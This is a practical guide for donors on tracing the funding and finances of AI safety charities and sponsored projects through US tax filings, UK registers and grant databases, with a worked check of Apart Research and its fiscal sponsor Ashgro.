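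A donor can sometimes learn more about a company from the filings of charities that fund it. A US charity that grants a US company more than $5,000 must list the grant on Schedule I of its Form 990. The draft of the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2026) tells charities to leave the column for tax-exempt category blank if the recipient is neither exempt nor a government body. A blank there suggests that the grant went to a business.

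A company may refuse to answer a donor's questions, and the refusal is not evidence of wrongdoing. But the donor gets no tax deduction and has no public return to check, so they have to rely on the grant agreement. It should state what the money will pay for, require a report on the spending, and specify what happens to any unspent money.

### Working from the funder's side

A group that files no return of its own may still appear on its funders' returns. The Joint Committee on Taxation explains that the amount of detail depends on which form the funder files.

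| Funder's form | Grant to a US group | Grant to a foreign group | Grant to an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990-PF (private foundation) | Named | Named | Named |
| 990 (larger charity) | Named above $5,000 | Region, purpose and amount above $5,000, but no name | Totals for each type of grant |
| 990-EZ (smaller charity) | Named above $5,000 | Apparently named above $5,000 | Amount above $5,000, but no name |

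Private foundations also list grants they have approved but not yet paid, so a reader can sometimes see next year's money coming.

For a sponsored project, the search starts with the sponsor's name and EIN, then moves to the column that gives each grant's purpose, where a funder may have named the project. Charities don't always fill in the EIN, as a witness named Walter complained in remarks quoted by Jewish Insider (2026), so it helps to search by name too. The purpose column can also be useless, because the IRS accepts "general support" even though it tells charities to avoid vague terms such as "scientific".

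Foreign groups are much harder to find. Schedule F, where a charity reports its grants abroad, has a column for the recipient's name, but the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule F (Form 990)* (2023) tell charities to leave it blank, which was still the rule for 2025. A $100,000 grant to a British research group is therefore nearly invisible if it comes from a charity that runs donor-advised funds, though the same grant from a family foundation would be public.

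Sending the money through an American intermediary doesn't make it easier to trace. If a charity gives $100,000 to a US organisation to pass on to a particular British group, the charity reports that grant on Schedule F too, so neither recipient's name has to appear.

The House Ways and Means Committee's *Foreign Grant Reporting Act H.R. 8290 One Pager* (2024) called it "nearly impossible" to identify foreign grantees from Schedule F. The bill would have required more information about them, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

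Checking such a group's finances is nearly impossible, though arithmetic occasionally helps. Ashgro's 2024 return, as reproduced by Siviq, lists $47,878 in total grants made by its Timaeus project. Ashgro had to name the recipient of one of them, a $30,000 grant to Effective Ventures' American charity. The remaining $17,878 exactly matches a grant to an unnamed organisation in "East Asia and the Pacific". Timaeus has a team in Melbourne, so the recipient may well be Australian, and Australia has a public charity register. But the region also includes Japan, Singapore and many other countries, so this is only a lead.

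Funders' own databases fill some of these gaps because they can name foreign groups and individuals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund all publish lists of grants. Manifund's *Trace*, a searchable database of AI safety grants, is a convenient place to start. It has separate pages for grants, funders and recipients, but it draws on public sources, so it can't include grants that nobody has made public.

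An entry in one of these databases may show what a funder recommended or promised, while a tax return normally shows what a charity paid or owed in a given year. A $300,000 award over three years can therefore appear as one grant in a database and as several payments elsewhere. The same gift can also appear twice as it passes from one charity to another, so adding up the entries may count it twice.

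### UK and other foreign groups

British charities publish their own accounts, which partly makes up for the gap in Schedule F. The Charity Commission's free online register, which covers England and Wales, shows a charity's trustees, income and spending, and usually has full accounts for all but the smallest charities. The accounts are due ten months after the financial year ends. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own regulators.

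For a project inside a British charity, the charity's accounts can be more useful than a Form 990. They normally show how much came into each significant restricted fund, how much the charity spent from it and how much was left. An American donor usually has to ask the sponsor for that final balance. The accounts are less useful on pay, because they typically give the number of highly paid staff in each £10,000 band without naming them.

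Many British charities are also companies, and some research groups are companies but not charities. Companies House, the UK's free company register, lists their directors, publishes their accounts and shows whether any filings are overdue. Small companies can often leave out their income and spending, so the accounts may show only what the company owned and owed at the end of the year.

A charity in England and Wales must give its latest accounts to anyone who asks, although it may charge a reasonable fee. A refusal is therefore a serious matter. A private company can decline to share anything beyond what it has filed. For other countries, the first step is to check for a public register. Canada's tax agency and Australia's charity regulator publish charities' returns.

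Checking a group with entities in two countries takes a search in each. For example, a donor could look up MATS's British company, MATS Research UK Ltd, on Companies House. If MATS sends the company a grant, Schedule F of MATS's Form 990 will give only the region, but Schedule R should give the company's name.

Effective Ventures used to house the Centre for the Governance of AI, so the centre's spending in those years could be in the accounts of Effective Ventures' British charity, the Form 990 of its American one, or both. A donor comparing the centre's budget over time would need to ask which charity employed its staff and held its grants in each year. For later years, the donor should ask for the legal name of each body that now receives gifts to the centre, then look those names up on the Charity Commission's register, on Companies House and in the IRS search. Even then, the donor may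 not find a single total for the whole organisation.

### A full check: Apart Research

Apart Research runs weekend research sprints and fellowships for people who want to work on AI safety. In 2024 it was a project inside Ashgro.

A group's fundraising appeal may name its sponsor. In a 2025 appeal on Manifund, for example, Apart Research budgeted $47,600 for accounting, legal support and nonprofit status from Ashgro (EIN 88-4232889).

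A donor should confirm a charity's status with the IRS, but other sites can help them find questions to ask. Holdings, a site that compiles charity data, lists Ashgro as an active public charity whose exemption the IRS recognised in January 2023, with no revocations. Charity Navigator's *Sangro Inc* page has the same EIN, city and mission statement. The matching EIN makes it very likely that this is the same charity, but the page doesn't explain the different name, which could be a name change or a mistake in the data. A donor should check the IRS's current record and ask Ashgro about the name before donating.

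**Finding the project's spending.** Apart was Ashgro's largest programme in 2024, at $520,593. Ashgro also gave separate figures for Timaeus and a project called Orthogonal, then named 15 others but gave only their combined total of $960,441. These four amounts add up to Ashgro's programme spending. Ashgro's 2023 return, excerpted by Intellispect, mentioned Apart only in the list of other programmes, without its own figure.

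**Finding the grants.** Grantable lists ten grants to Ashgro for 2024. Two of them, both from Manifold for Charity, mention Apart. They total $64,010, about 12% of what Apart spent. The largest of the ten, $1,176,285 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, was for "general nonprofit support". Some of it may have been for Apart, but the return doesn't show that.

The ten grants total about $2.55 million, while Ashgro reported $4.19 million in contributions. The other $1.6 million could include gifts from individuals or foreign funders, as well as grants that the funder recorded in a different year.

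Apart said in its appeal that it had raised about $680,000 in the previous 12 months from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Open Philanthropy. That is plausible for a project that spent $520,593 in 2024. The $159,000 difference doesn't mean money is missing, because the first figure is money raised, the second is money spent, and they cover different 12-month periods.

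Manifold for Charity is not among the three funders, though it made two grants for Apart in 2024. Apart may have received that money before its 12 months began, or it may have named whoever recommended a grant instead of the charity that paid it. Ashgro's fee is easier to check. The $47,600 is 5% of Apart's proposed $954,800 budget, the bottom of the 5–10% range Ashgro advertises.

**Ashgro, the sponsor, had enough money to cover its donor-restricted funds in full.** Those funds totaled $2.91 million at the end of 2024, when Ashgro had $3.19 million in cash and savings and owed only about $155,000. An independent accountant had audited its statements. This is the most reassuring part of the check, and it is the test that the Federation of Neighborhood Centers' projects needed.

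Ashgro's 2023 return reported no restricted funds, but an audit later found that donors had restricted $1,519,374 of the charity's $1,637,653 in net assets. Ashgro explained the correction on its 2024 return. Someone who had read only the 2023 return would have thought that the charity could spend all its reserves as it liked.

The public record doesn't show how much of the $2.91 million was for Apart, what its staff earned, who supplied most of its money, or whether the $520,593 includes Ashgro's fee. Apart made a grant of $12,082, which matches an entry for an unnamed European organisation on Schedule F. A donor could ask Apart about all of this, starting with its balance at Ashgro.

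The check is now partly out of date. An Every.org page, *Apart Research*, describes Apart as a 501(c)(3) organisation with its own EIN, 41-5214746. A new donor should confirm that number with the IRS and ask Apart for its approval letter. If Ashgro transferred Apart's remaining money to the new charity, Ashgro's Schedule I for that year should list the grant, with Apart's name and the amount transferred.

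### Warning signs and innocent explanations

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The receipt is in another organisation's name | A sponsor or platform charity legally received the gift | Ask the group to explain the route, and confirm it with the organisation on the receipt |
| The EIN doesn't match the group | The number belongs to a sponsor, or the group has since become a separate charity | Look up both numbers and ask when the change happened |
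| The IRS has revoked the group's exemption | It missed three returns and has applied for reinstatement | Ask for the application and any reply from the IRS |
| The return is late | The group has an extension, or the IRS hasn't released the return yet | Ask for a copy and the date of filing |
| The charity pays a company that an insider owns | The company offered the best price, and directors with no conflict approved the contract | Read Schedule L, and ask for the competing quotes and the board minutes |

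A single gift can legitimately involve three names. The donation page for *The Fund For AI Safety* names Ashgro as the fund's host. A donor there would expect a receipt from Every.org, which then sends the money to Ashgro for the fund's work.

A return can also look late when it isn't. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund signed its 2024 return on Monday, November 17, 2025, which was the extended deadline that year because the usual date, November 15, fell on a Saturday.

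A revoked exemption calls for more caution, because a donor who gives before the IRS restores it may not get a deduction, even if the lapse was an accident. Waiting is safer, as is giving through a fiscal sponsor that has agreed to take on the work.

Payments to an insider's company are the hardest to judge from outside, because a fair contract and an inflated one can look the same on Schedule L. Suppose the institute pays $120,000 to a software company that its director owns. Three quotes near that price would be good evidence that the deal was fair. If the board never asked for another quote, a donor has much less reason to accept the director's assurance.

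### Where to complain

Writing to the charity's board first is usually best, since a director may be able to fix a mistake within days. If the reply is poor, or the directors are part of the problem, a donor can go to a regulator.

People can use Form 13909 to report a tax-exempt organisation to the IRS for problems such as excessive pay to insiders, campaigning for a candidate or refusing to show a return. They can send it by post, fax or email. A useful complaint gives dates and amounts and attaches the relevant pages of supporting documents. The IRS can't tell the sender what it did about the complaint, and it won't recover a donor's money.

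The state attorney general is the better choice if a charity has spent a restricted gift on something else or raised money with false claims. You can complain to the attorney general of any state where the charity is incorporated, operates or raises money. An attorney general can also act against a company that deceives the public. Complaints about charities in England and Wales go to the Charity Commission.

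A complaint about a sponsored project should give the sponsor's name and EIN, because the regulator may have no record of the project.
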